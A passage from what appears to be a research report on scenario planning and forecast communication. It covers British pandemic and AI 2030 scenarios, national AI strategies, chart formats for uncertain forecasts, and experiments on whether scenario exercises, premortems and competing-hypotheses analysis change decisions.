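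Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who gave evidence to the inquiry, agrees with Hallett. He says that researchers' threat assessments regularly included coronaviruses, but that British planning remained focused on influenza.

House's argument is strongest against the idea that naming the right virus in advance would have settled how to respond. It is weaker against the charge that the risk assessments left out a large outbreak of another disease, since anyone can check that in the documents. People running an inquiry after a disaster know which scenario was missing, and will find it easier to call that scenario obvious. Hallett accepts that expecting full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale would have been unreasonable.

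Her third recommendation is to assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, rather than a single worst case. She also wants planners to give less weight to how likely a scenario is, because an improbable event can still do enormous harm. The 2019 assessment excluded anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. But likelihood still has to count for something, because a government that ignored it altogether would have no reason to spend less on a remote danger than on a probable one.

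In 2021 the government replaced its Pandemic Flu Readiness Board with one that covers a broader range of diseases, and its 2022 risk assessment included more general pandemic scenarios. In 2024 Hallett still called this a work in progress. All four governments in the United Kingdom have since replied to her report, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. New scenarios and replies are weak evidence of better preparation. The old assessments also had more than one scenario, but they weren't linked to spending and equipment. A testing system that could expand for different kinds of disease would be much better evidence.

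### Five British scenarios for AI

The British government's AI scenarios avoid several of these faults. The Government Office for Science built the June 2026 set from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share the leading technology, how secure it is, how much people use it, how far it replaces workers, and how well countries cooperate.

The office developed its method in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. The first version had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In the 2026 version, each of the six uncertainties is scored from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 possible combinations, though many would make no sense.

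| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good news. A 5 for job displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them.

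The experts chose the original scenarios for variety, so counting them doesn't show how likely an outcome is. AI progress continues or accelerates in three of the five futures, but that doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of doing so.

The set's main strength is separating the technology from its effects. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same score for capability. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In the second, two American companies dominate the market and British unemployment rises to recession levels. A minister who had settled on a forecast of AI's capability would still need to prepare for both.

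The five futures also leave out some combinations of capability and safety. Both futures with middling capability are fairly secure, while the only one with extremely capable AI is the least secure. None shows progress continuing at its present pace while safety fails badly, or AI advancing very rapidly and staying under control. A team working on AI safety might want to add those two.

In the British scenarios, even a capability score of 1, at the slow end, means that AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026. A government that relied only on this set would have no scenario in which progress stopped. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, another set of five scenarios for policymakers, ranges from a new "AI winter", a long slump in progress and investment, to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

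### Neutral names and a preferred future

The British scenarios have names such as "Open Frontier" rather than labels such as "optimistic" or "worst case". Desirability still affected which futures the office included. In 2026 it added "Augmented Growth", partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That aim is reasonable, but a set of scenarios can balance risks and opportunities without covering the range of what could happen.

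In its guidance, the office also asks readers which scenario is "best" for the United Kingdom or for their own objective. It recommends an exercise called backcasting, in which policymakers start from the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would bring it about. Governments need to decide what they want because they can influence events. But a team that did only this exercise could end up with a detailed plan for the future it most wants and no plan for the others.

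The guidance includes some protection against this. It tells policymakers to test each plan in all five futures, to consider unexpected shocks, and to ask whether people elsewhere would prefer a different future. It also tells them to work out what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching, although it leaves each department to choose its own signposts.

The Government Office for Science left all British government action out of its scenarios. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which presented the original set, explains that policymakers need to test new ideas against futures that do not already include them. Otherwise, a scenario might assume the success of the policy being tested.

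### What one department did with them

A Government Office for Science case study describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to its own work. The department took advanced AI as given and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It reasoned that the important question was how the health system would use and benefit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist.

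This is a partial version of single-scenario fixation. The department still considered three quite different futures, but it treated one of the six uncertainties as settled. It may have had a good reason, since fast progress could put the most strain on existing plans. But slow progress can damage a health service too. In Slow Burn, many start-ups collapse after a market crash, AI still occasionally needs human help, and public opposition deters some uses in healthcare. A hospital that had trained fewer staff because it expected AI to do their work would then be short of people, and new clinicians take years to train. The department would not have found that problem by considering only its three futures.

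It is also hard to tell whether the scenarios have changed any policy. The office says that departments have used them widely to test policies and that they are in regular demand. In the case study, the department interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI experts and used the results to improve its scenarios, but the study doesn't name a policy, budget or contract that the department changed as a result.

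A policy that works in every future tested needs no changes, so the lack of an example of a changed policy doesn't prove that the exercise failed. More convincing evidence would be a record of what a department planned beforehand, which scenario exposed a weakness, and what the department did about it.

The timing may also have limited their influence. The office developed the first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, and replaced it 14 months later. The new edition cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from around four minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A department that takes a year to apply a scenario set could be working with an outdated picture of AI, even if it considers every future in the set.

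### Do national strategies assume a race?

Governments may be most likely to assume a single future when they think about their rivals. Rivalry continues in all five futures in the British set. Even in Augmented Growth, which scores highest for cooperation, countries fear losing their advantage and suspect one another of breaking shared safety rules. The Government Office for Science lists continued global competition among its key findings and says American policy has moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" approach.

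The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race* and opened it by describing a contest for global dominance. It also proposed in the strategy that the Labor Department plan for a range of possible effects on jobs. The administration appears to have taken the race as given but treated AI's effect on workers as uncertain, much as the British health department assumed a fixed level of AI capability and left other questions open.

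China's State Council set dated targets in its 2017 AI plan, the last of which was for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Targets show what a government wants, but they don't show whether officials expect to meet them or have a plan for falling short.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows for uncertainty about the technology. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developers used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and it lets the European Commission change that threshold. The threshold works somewhat like a signpost, because it is measurable and crossing it brings extra duties. But it applies to individual models, so officials couldn't use it to tell which of several futures was arriving.

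Talk of an AI race, like a confident forecast, is weak evidence of what a government plans for, but it can still do harm. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could encourage a race and lead developers to neglect safety. Unlike the spread of a virus, a race depends partly on what each government expects the others to do.

A government that assumes the race is inevitable could fail to prepare for an agreement that later becomes possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developing ways to check whether countries are keeping an AI agreement costs 2 units and would be worth 20 if a rival became willing to sign one. If there is a 15% chance of that, the expected benefit is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so the work is worth doing, as it would be at any chance above 10%. A government that was certain of the race would expect no benefit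 and would not do the work. If the rival then became willing to sign, neither side could check the other's compliance, and the talks might fail for that reason. Officials could easily take the failure as proof that the race had been inevitable.

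## Which charts and probability formats keep a range of outcomes in view?

Charts that show separate outcomes as lines or countable dots often convey a range better than a single figure or a shaded band. In one experiment, dots also led to better decisions. Asking people to give every possible outcome a probability widens the ranges they write down, but usually also makes them more confident in their best guess. Most of this evidence comes from members of the public judging buses, temperatures and epidemics. Nobody appears to have tested these formats on AI timelines.

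### One forecast in five formats

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and a median year of 2050 if AGI comes. This forecast can illustrate the main formats.

| Format | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| Single date | "2050" |
| Interval | A bar from 2039 to 2065, covering the middle half of the dates if AGI comes this century |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots, each worth 5%: four before 2039, four from 2039 to 2050, four from 2050 to 2065, four from 2065 to 2100, and four set aside for "not this century" |
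| Animated draws | One possible outcome at a time, such as 2044, then 2071, then "not this century", each appearing as often as its probability implies |
| Multiple-forecast chart | A line for each expert, showing how their probability of AGI rises over the years |

Eight of the 20 dots fall before 2050, so a reader can count them to get a 40% chance of AGI by then, which the single date does not show.

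A chart or probability format can help people understand a forecast, report a wider range of outcomes or make a better decision, but a format that does one of these may not do the others. Researchers have tested the effect on decisions least. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) cites a review which found that only 6% of quantitative evaluations of decision-support charts included a decision task.

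### Understanding the forecast

In three experiments on temperature estimates, Savelli and Joslyn found in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (2013) that intervals had advantages over single-figure forecasts. But when the researchers drew the interval as a picture, some participants thought it showed how the temperature would rise and fall during the day. Almost nobody made this mistake when the interval appeared only in words, and the pictures brought no advantage. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) calls this misreading a deterministic construal error, in which the reader takes an expression of uncertainty for a definite statement about something else.

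Someone could similarly misread a bar from 2039 to 2065 as a gradual transition that begins in 2039 and takes 26 years. A sentence would be safer: "If AGI comes this century, there is an even chance that it arrives between 2039 and 2065."

People misread hurricane maps in a similar way. American forecasters draw a cone around a storm's likely path. The cone widens because the path is harder to predict further ahead, but some viewers think the storm will grow. In 2017, Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr compared cones with maps that showed a set of individual forecast tracks. The tracks gave people a better sense of where the storm was more or less likely to go, but people gave too much weight to a single track when it crossed the place they were judging.

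Shaded bands also hide how the forecasts inside them are distributed. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 440 American adults sets of 22 temperature forecasts based on climate models. Some people saw all 22 lines, some saw nine of them, and others saw a shaded band around the median. The researchers asked which pattern the forecasts followed, such as evenly spread, bunched in the middle or split into two groups. People who saw all the lines were generally more accurate. Their largest lead was for evenly spread forecasts, where they scored 64 percentage points higher than people who saw a band that also marked the middle 50%. People who saw bands tended to assume that the forecasts bunched in the middle even when they did not.

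Suppose half of a panel expects AGI around 2030 and the other half around 2060. A shaded band on a chart would cover both dates and the decades between them, and its median line could run through the 2040s, when hardly anyone on the panel expects AGI. Separate lines for the two groups would show the disagreement.

The test somewhat favoured the line charts, because the researchers drew the answer options as lines too. When the options instead showed points for a single year, the line charts' advantage was less consistent.

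Readers also tend to treat the edge of a chart's visible range as the limit of what could happen. Asked for a realistic upper limit on warming, people who saw bands were more likely to choose the lower of two values. This is unsurprising because a 95% band can leave out the most extreme forecasts, but that omission also makes the band's edge a poor guide to the worst case. In a second experiment, Zou and her co-authors drew the outlying forecasts very faintly. In one condition, this made people 23 percentage points less likely to choose the higher limit, although only 2% of all participants said they couldn't see the faintest lines.

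Animated draws are most useful for comparing two uncertain quantities. The review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes a study by Jessica Hullman and colleagues in which people compared two or three quantities more accurately with animated draws than with error bars or violin plots (shapes whose width shows how likely each value is). Someone wondering which of two AI companies will reach a milestone first could watch how often each one comes first in the animation.

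However, an improbable outcome is easy to miss in an animation. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), Kale and colleagues used a 20-frame animation that ran at 2.5 frames a second and repeated every eight seconds. An outcome with a 5% chance would appear in about one frame per loop, for 0.4 seconds.

Dotplots show every outcome, and they can reveal two separate peaks that an interval would hide, as *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) illustrates. But many people have never seen one. In pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants found a dotplot fuzzier than a smooth probability curve, but after the researchers added an explanation, a second group found it more concrete.

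### Reporting a wider range

During the pandemic, dozens of research groups published forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, much as several groups now publish AI timelines. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) ran three studies with 1,299 people, using charts that showed each group's forecast as a line. They varied the number of lines and measured how much participants trusted the charts and how well they predicted the trend. According to *Striking a Balance* (2024), a later study of similar charts, this work led to a recommendation of six to nine lines. People trusted charts with many forecasts less than charts that showed an interval or no uncertainty. Showing the disagreement between forecasts may therefore reduce trust.

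*Striking a Balance* reports two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, that used real forecasts from five dates in the pandemic. Participants weren't told which disease the forecasts covered. They predicted the number of deaths four weeks ahead and gave a range. The table compares three designs in the first experiment with a chart showing every forecast. With that chart, the average range was about 159 units wide.

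| What the chart showed | Change in width of range | How often the range contained the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average forecast | 68 narrower | Less often |
| A shaded interval | No clear change | Less often |
| Eight representative forecasts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people an average instead of the individual forecasts made the ranges they gave about 43% narrower. Showing a shaded interval kept their ranges wide, but people positioned them less accurately.

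The researchers' software sorted all the forecasts into eight groups by where they ended and chose one from each group, even if the group was a single outlier. People who saw these eight made better predictions than people who saw every forecast. Their average error was lower by 14.7 units in the first experiment and 10.0 in the second, from a baseline of roughly 92. They were also less surprised by what happened. The second result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

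Another design joined the groups of forecasts into a network of possible paths. It widened people's ranges by 43 units, and those ranges contained the true figure more often. But participants rated the chart less trustworthy and less accurate.

The same method could be used to thin a crowded chart of AI timelines, keeping the unusual forecasts rather than several that agree. Readers may still focus on one line or on an incidental feature of the chart. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, found that some readers relied on features such as the point where two lines crossed. On a timeline chart, that point would be the year for which two experts happened to give the same probability, and AGI is no more likely to arrive then than in other years. Before their experiments, Zou and colleagues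 interviewed three specialists who work with several models at once. One said that readers often look at a single scenario because they "only have time to look at one".

### Giving every outcome a probability

A planner can also ask people to assign probabilities across the whole range of outcomes. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the scale of possible answers into intervals and asked people to give each one a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. For an AI timeline, the intervals might start with 2027–2030 and end with "after 2100 or never".

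The list of outcomes has to include unwelcome ones. Haran and his co-authors describe an online calculator from the mortgage company Freddie Mac that accepted any yearly change in house prices from 0% to 100% but rejected a fall. Average American prices then fell between 2007 and 2010, at one point by 12% a year.

In the first two experiments, people estimated the high temperature in an American city one month ahead. The researchers calculated each person's 90% range by starting with the interval that person thought most likely and adding neighbouring intervals until their combined probability reached 90%.

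| | Asked directly for a 90% range | Gave every interval a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 103 people: range contained the true temperature | 74% | 88% |
| Pittsburgh: average width of range | 23.6°F | 31.8°F |
| Washington, 116 people: range contained the true temperature | 29% | 74% |

The method greatly reduced overconfidence as the researchers measured it, but the midpoints of the ranges were no closer to the true temperature. The ranges' width also depended on how finely the researchers divided the scale. Two safety teams with the same beliefs about AI might therefore report different ranges if one used single years and the other used decades.

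In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) suspected that the form itself was widening the ranges, because someone faced with ten boxes may put a little probability in each, even in boxes they consider impossible. They therefore asked people for a best guess and measured everyone's confidence in it with the same questions, whether or not they had filled in the boxes. They ran ten studies about upcoming sports games and other people's preferences, and preregistered them by publishing their plans before collecting the data.

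The wider ranges appeared again in most of the studies that measured them, but confidence usually rose. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score and estimated the chance that their guess was within five points of the true score. These estimates averaged 4.3 percentage points higher among fans who also filled in the intervals than among those who gave only a guess. The fans as a whole were overconfident, putting this chance at 60.5% on average when only 37.7% of their guesses were that close.

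The last two studies help explain the rise. When people just ticked the outcomes they thought possible, their confidence did not clearly change, but giving the outcomes probabilities raised the stated chance of being right by about 5 points. Most people had put more than half of the probability on the three intervals nearest their guess, and seeing this may have reassured them. When people ticked the possible outcomes first and then gave probabilities, more than 60% gave some probability to outcomes they had not ticked, which supports Hu and Simmons's suspicion about the form.

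Haran and colleagues had also reported that the benefit lasted, because people considered a broader range of values when they later gave an ordinary 90% range. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this lasting benefit. The effect they did find seemed to shrink as people made more predictions, and they tested no experts.

The football fans who rated their confidence higher were more willing to bet on their guess, but the width of their range had almost no relation to betting. A wider range on paper may therefore have little effect on what people do unless the organisation uses it to set its reserves.

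### Making a better decision

The best evidence that a format improves decisions comes from an experiment about catching a bus. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked 408 people when they would leave for the bus stop and paid them according to the results. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. Leaving home early wasted time, but leaving late risked missing the bus. People preparing for AI face a similar tradeoff between the risks of acting too early and too late.

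Each person used one type of display for up to 40 decisions and learned after each one when the bus had come. People who saw 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw a single predicted time. Their decisions also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 points instead of about 7. People who saw a curve showing the chance that the bus had not yet come did nearly as well. For the AI panel's forecast, the same kind of curve would fall from 100% today to 80% in 2039, 60% in 2050, 40% in 2065 and 20% in 2100.

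Written probabilities were less reliable. Some people read only the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. The 60% and 99% versions worked fairly well, but the 85% version was little better than the single predicted time. A writer who sums up a timeline as "an 85% chance that AGI comes after 2035" also chooses one threshold for every reader, and it may not suit their decisions.

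Practice probably accounts for much of the benefit. People using the best displays improved their decisions by about 5 percentage points during the experiment, which matched their final lead over people who saw only a single predicted time. That second group hardly improved. People planning for the arrival of AGI won't get this kind of practice, because they can't make 40 attempts and see the result after each one.

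The best format also depends on the task. In a fantasy sports game used by Kale and colleagues, people estimated how much a new player would improve a team's chances and decided whether to pay for the player. According to Oral and colleagues, people estimated best with dotplots but decided best with intervals and smooth probability curves, two of the weaker formats in the bus experiment.

Oral's team then compared estimates and decisions directly in two experiments with 601 people. The first was inconclusive. In the second, people were slightly more accurate when they made decisions than when they only made estimates, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The researchers conclude that a test of understanding can't safely replace a test of decisions.

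In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain an AI system's predictions were. The experiment used individual predictions, such as whether a loan applicant was a good risk, not forecasts about the future of AI.

A chart can also change how alarmed people feel without adding information. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) showed 2,549 people the same death figures in 34 kinds of chart. Charts of the running total, which can only rise, consistently made people think the risk was greater. A curve showing the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year also only rises, so it might look more alarming than a chart of the probability that AGI will arrive in each year, though nobody seems to have tested this.

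### Should scenarios have probabilities?

All of these formats need forecasts or probabilities, and many scenario sets deliberately leave probabilities out. Climate scientists argued about this in 2001. The IPCC had published a set of emissions scenarios the year before and described them all as equally sound. Combined with climate models, the scenarios implied warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

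Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge how serious the danger was without knowing how likely the high end was. He argued that if experts refused to estimate this, people who knew less would guess instead. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated observations, whereas the future of society happens once and depends on choices people have yet to make. They feared that expert guesses would look more scientific than they were and hide the real uncertainty.

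Other people did supply the missing probabilities, as Schneider had predicted. In *Science* that July, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C. They stated their assumption openly, which most readers would not do. Someone who spread the probability evenly from 1.4°C to 5.8°C would put the chance of more than 4.5°C at about 30%:

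(5.8 − 4.5) ÷ (5.8 − 1.4) = 0.30

Someone who assumed the probability peaked in the middle and fell steadily to zero at both ends would put it at about 17%. Nothing in the scenarios would justify either reader's figure. People who later called RCP8.5 "business as usual" also implied a likelihood that its modellers had not calculated.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choices is a good reason not to publish one fixed set of probabilities, but experts could still give a separate set for each policy. False precision is harder to avoid because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. A figure of 45% for fast AI progress may rest on no better evidence than 30% or 60%.

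AI outlooks now differ in whether they assign probabilities to their scenarios. The British government's five scenarios have none. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), written for European decision-makers, assigns probabilities to its three projections for the next 36 months: 5% for a plateau, 50% for continued progress and 45% for accelerated progress.

The institute links these figures to 33 proposed measures. It labels 20 of them "no regret", meaning they are worth taking in any of the three futures. Eight are for continued or accelerated progress, which have a combined probability of 95%. The remaining five, including contingency plans for severe job losses, are only for accelerated progress, which has a probability of 45%. A reader of the British set could also sort measures by the futures in which they help, but couldn't tell from it how likely those futures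 were.

Publishing probabilities may lead a reader to drop the plateau because it has only a 5% chance, much as the British health department dropped its slow futures. People may also ignore a stated probability, as participants in the stock market experiment did with a 30% chance. The institute also adds a hopeful version of each area of life, headed "If done right", in which people might work 10 to 20 hours a week. It gives these versions no probability, so a reader could easily mistake one for a fourth forecast.

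The 45% is also far from the 14% that economists gave the "rapid" scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two groups defined fast progress differently and looked at different periods, but a planner who saw only one might trust it too much.

The planner may not have to choose between a 45% and a 14% chance of fast progress. Suppose a contingency plan for job losses is useful only if progress is fast. At 45%, the plan is worth paying for if it would then save more than 2.2 times its cost (1 ÷ 0.45). At 14%, it would have to save more than 7.1 times its cost. The choice of probability therefore changes the decision only for plans that would save between 2.2 and 7.1 times their cost. A plan that would save ten times its cost is worth paying for at either probability.

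## Do scenario sets, exercises and prompts change decisions?

Scenario sets, exercises and prompts can change decisions, but few experiments have measured decisions. In the most direct comparison of scenarios with forecasts, people who saw scenarios were more likely to choose a policy that did well across many futures. Other exercises changed people's confidence or stated probabilities, but those changes may not affect what people do. Organisations already run such exercises about AI, but nobody appears to have tested one against a comparison group.

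### Explaining a second outcome

Explaining how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether explaining a different outcome undoes this effect. They gave students case files on a successful and an unsuccessful fire fighter, and analysed 307 students' answers. The files contained no overall evidence that taking risks helps or hurts a fire fighter. Some students explained why one possibility might be true (that taking risks helps, hurts or makes no difference), and others explained two in turn. All of them then rated the true link between risk-taking and success from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no link.

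Students who explained only a positive link gave an average rating of 10.1, and those who explained only a negative link gave 5.9, compared with 8.2 for students who explained nothing. Every group that explained two possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, so the second explanation had removed the effect of the first, even when the two possibilities were not opposites.

In a study of 548 students, explaining both a narrow win and an easy win by the same team in an imaginary football match also removed the bias. Hirt and Markman think people who give a second explanation realize the result is less predictable than it seemed, and then consider other outcomes without being asked. The fire fighter study supports this, since students who had explained two links were just as likely to mention a link they had not explained as one they had.

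But the alternative has to be plausible. In the last study, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division in 1993.

| What the fans explained first | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
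| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Florida Marlins were a new team, and new teams usually do very badly. Explaining how the Marlins might win, as well as how the Expos might, left fans almost as confident in the Expos as explaining only an Expos win. An AI company that asks its staff to explain a far-fetched failure may likewise leave them as sure of success as before.

The exercise brought people's estimates back to those of people who had done no exercise, but those estimates may not have been sensible. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, although on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. If the Phillies also deserved at least 46%, the other five teams would have had to share 8% or less. The fans also had no influence over the result, whereas people in the tax return experiment were predicting their own work, and there even a plausible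 pessimistic story made little difference.

### When every scenario starts to seem likely

Schoemaker's business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. He suggested that scenarios offset one bias, overconfidence, with another, the conjunction fallacy.

The two errors may not cancel out. Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that scenario exercises could raise the probabilities people gave to many outcomes at once, so that they added up to well over 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more susceptible than those who relied on one big theory, perhaps because their open-mindedness made it easier to believe each story in turn.

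A planner can notice the problem by adding up the probabilities, but rescaling them to 100% does not fully correct it. Suppose an exercise adds 10 percentage points to each of the three futures in the earlier example, turning 45%, 35% and 20% into 55%, 45% and 30%. These total 130%, and dividing each by 1.3 gives about 42%, 35% and 23%, so about three points have moved from the most likely future to the least likely one. That shift could be an improvement if the planner had been neglecting rapid progress, but the exercise would have produced it even if the original figures had been correct.

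### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues reviewed the research and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment, all with students. One of these, by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, found that using scenarios reduced the effect of a problem's wording on students' decisions and led students to rate their own decisions more highly. A field study had linked scenario planning with higher profits, but successful companies may be more likely to use scenario planning in the first place.

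Phadnis and his co-authors studied executives, government planners and other specialists at three one-day workshops. American transport agencies had invited these experts to help assess investments in roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. The experts judged each investment before the workshop and again after working through one scenario in a group. In the afternoon, they saw how the other groups had judged the investments in other scenarios, then gave their final judgments.

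Experts gave judgments at the start and end of workshops at a state transport department and an ocean port. A judgment counted as changed if the expert's advice changed or their confidence shifted even slightly. At the transport department, 55% of 343 judgments changed, but experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgments beforehand and 157 afterwards. At the port, 69% of 285 judgments changed, while average confidence stayed at 81%. The workshops had no control group, so some of these changes may have come from asking the same question twice.

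The direction of the changes is more informative, because experts at the port who changed their judgments after working through one scenario tended to move towards their group's view of the investment in that scenario. When the group had found the investment useful, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. However, the group's view came from the same experts' votes. An expert who had become more favourable to a railway line while working through the scenario would probably have voted for it too, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent.

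Scenarios changed the most confident judgments least. At the port, 37% of the judgments that experts had called certain changed after one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgments. This is discouraging for anyone trying to reach people fixated on one future. However, the difference may partly reflect the scale, because someone already certain that an investment is right cannot become more favourable to it.

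The third workshop came closest to measuring a decision. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for that type.

| Strategy | Before the workshop | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
| Second most flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

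This change is desirable, since flexible plans are easier to adapt when the expected future doesn't arrive. But the researchers pointed out in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, so the experts may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. In their statistical test, the researchers also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. Half of the choices still favored the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that American infrastructure may have been in such poor repair that the experts wanted work to start whatever the future held.

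### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) did have a comparison group in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, balancing income against environmental protection. They randomly assigned participants to explore the options on a computer display that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts.

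Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023) reports a talk in which co-author Andrew Parker described the experiment. Of 79 possible policy combinations, participants could explore 18 with fairly high expected value, five of which were robust. The two groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding policies with high expected value. But the scenario group chose the robust policies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

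The forecast group was also more likely to agree that they had tended to picture a single future and plan for it. This is one of the few experimental results directly about single-scenario fixation. It relies on self-reports, but the difference in people's choices is consistent with them.

Only the forecast display gave likelihoods, so the experiment can't show whether the scenarios helped or the probabilities hindered. Testing a scenario display with probabilities would help separate these effects. It is also debatable whether the scenario group chose better. Both groups' choices were reasonable by expected value, and a robust policy is preferable mainly for someone who gives bad outcomes more weight than expected value does, or who distrusts the probabilities.

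According to Columbia Climate School's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the researchers originally planned to test a more ambitious idea. They expected scenarios to help people design a successful new strategy that was not among the options they started with. The published result is about choosing between options, so it is weaker evidence that scenarios help people invent better plans, which is often what planners want from them.

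Attention to bad futures was more useful in the fishery task than in the phone and tablet experiment because the fishery task required a policy that would work under conditions nobody could predict. In the phone and tablet experiment, students needed an accurate figure for next week's demand. The hopeful and gloomy scenarios they received were irrelevant to that figure and made their forecasts and production plans worse.

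### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Supporters often cite earlier work by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that people are 30% better at identifying the reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened.

In *The premortem*, Collins describes a more direct test by Beth Veinott and colleagues (2010). They had 178 university students each use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions to the problems they had found, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

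The premortem therefore lowered confidence more than an ordinary list of drawbacks did, but this doesn't show that it improved the plan. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the later rise in confidence could mean either that they had fixed real weaknesses or that they felt reassured by having tried. To test whether the plans improved, researchers would need to have independent judges rate the revised plans or have people carry them out.

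A premortem also starts by assuming failure, so it produces reasons for failure whether the plan is good or bad. It usually covers one plan, and participants don't have to compare that plan with another or consider a future in which it succeeds too slowly to matter. A safety team that has settled on a method could do a premortem on it every year without considering a different method.

### Comparing hypotheses

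At the Central Intelligence Agency, Richards Heuer developed a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every reasonable explanation, mark the evidence that is inconsistent with each, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop them from looking only for evidence that supports the explanation they already prefer.

In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who had no special method. The trained group judged the usefulness of information better, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and consistent. A simple calculation helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

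Dhami and Mandel, with Ian Belton, reported similarly disappointing results in 2019. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Trained analysts skipped some of its steps, the evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent. The two papers share authors and concern small groups working on short exercises, so they don't rule out a benefit in long investigations. But they are a reason not to assume that a method works just because it makes people write down the alternatives.

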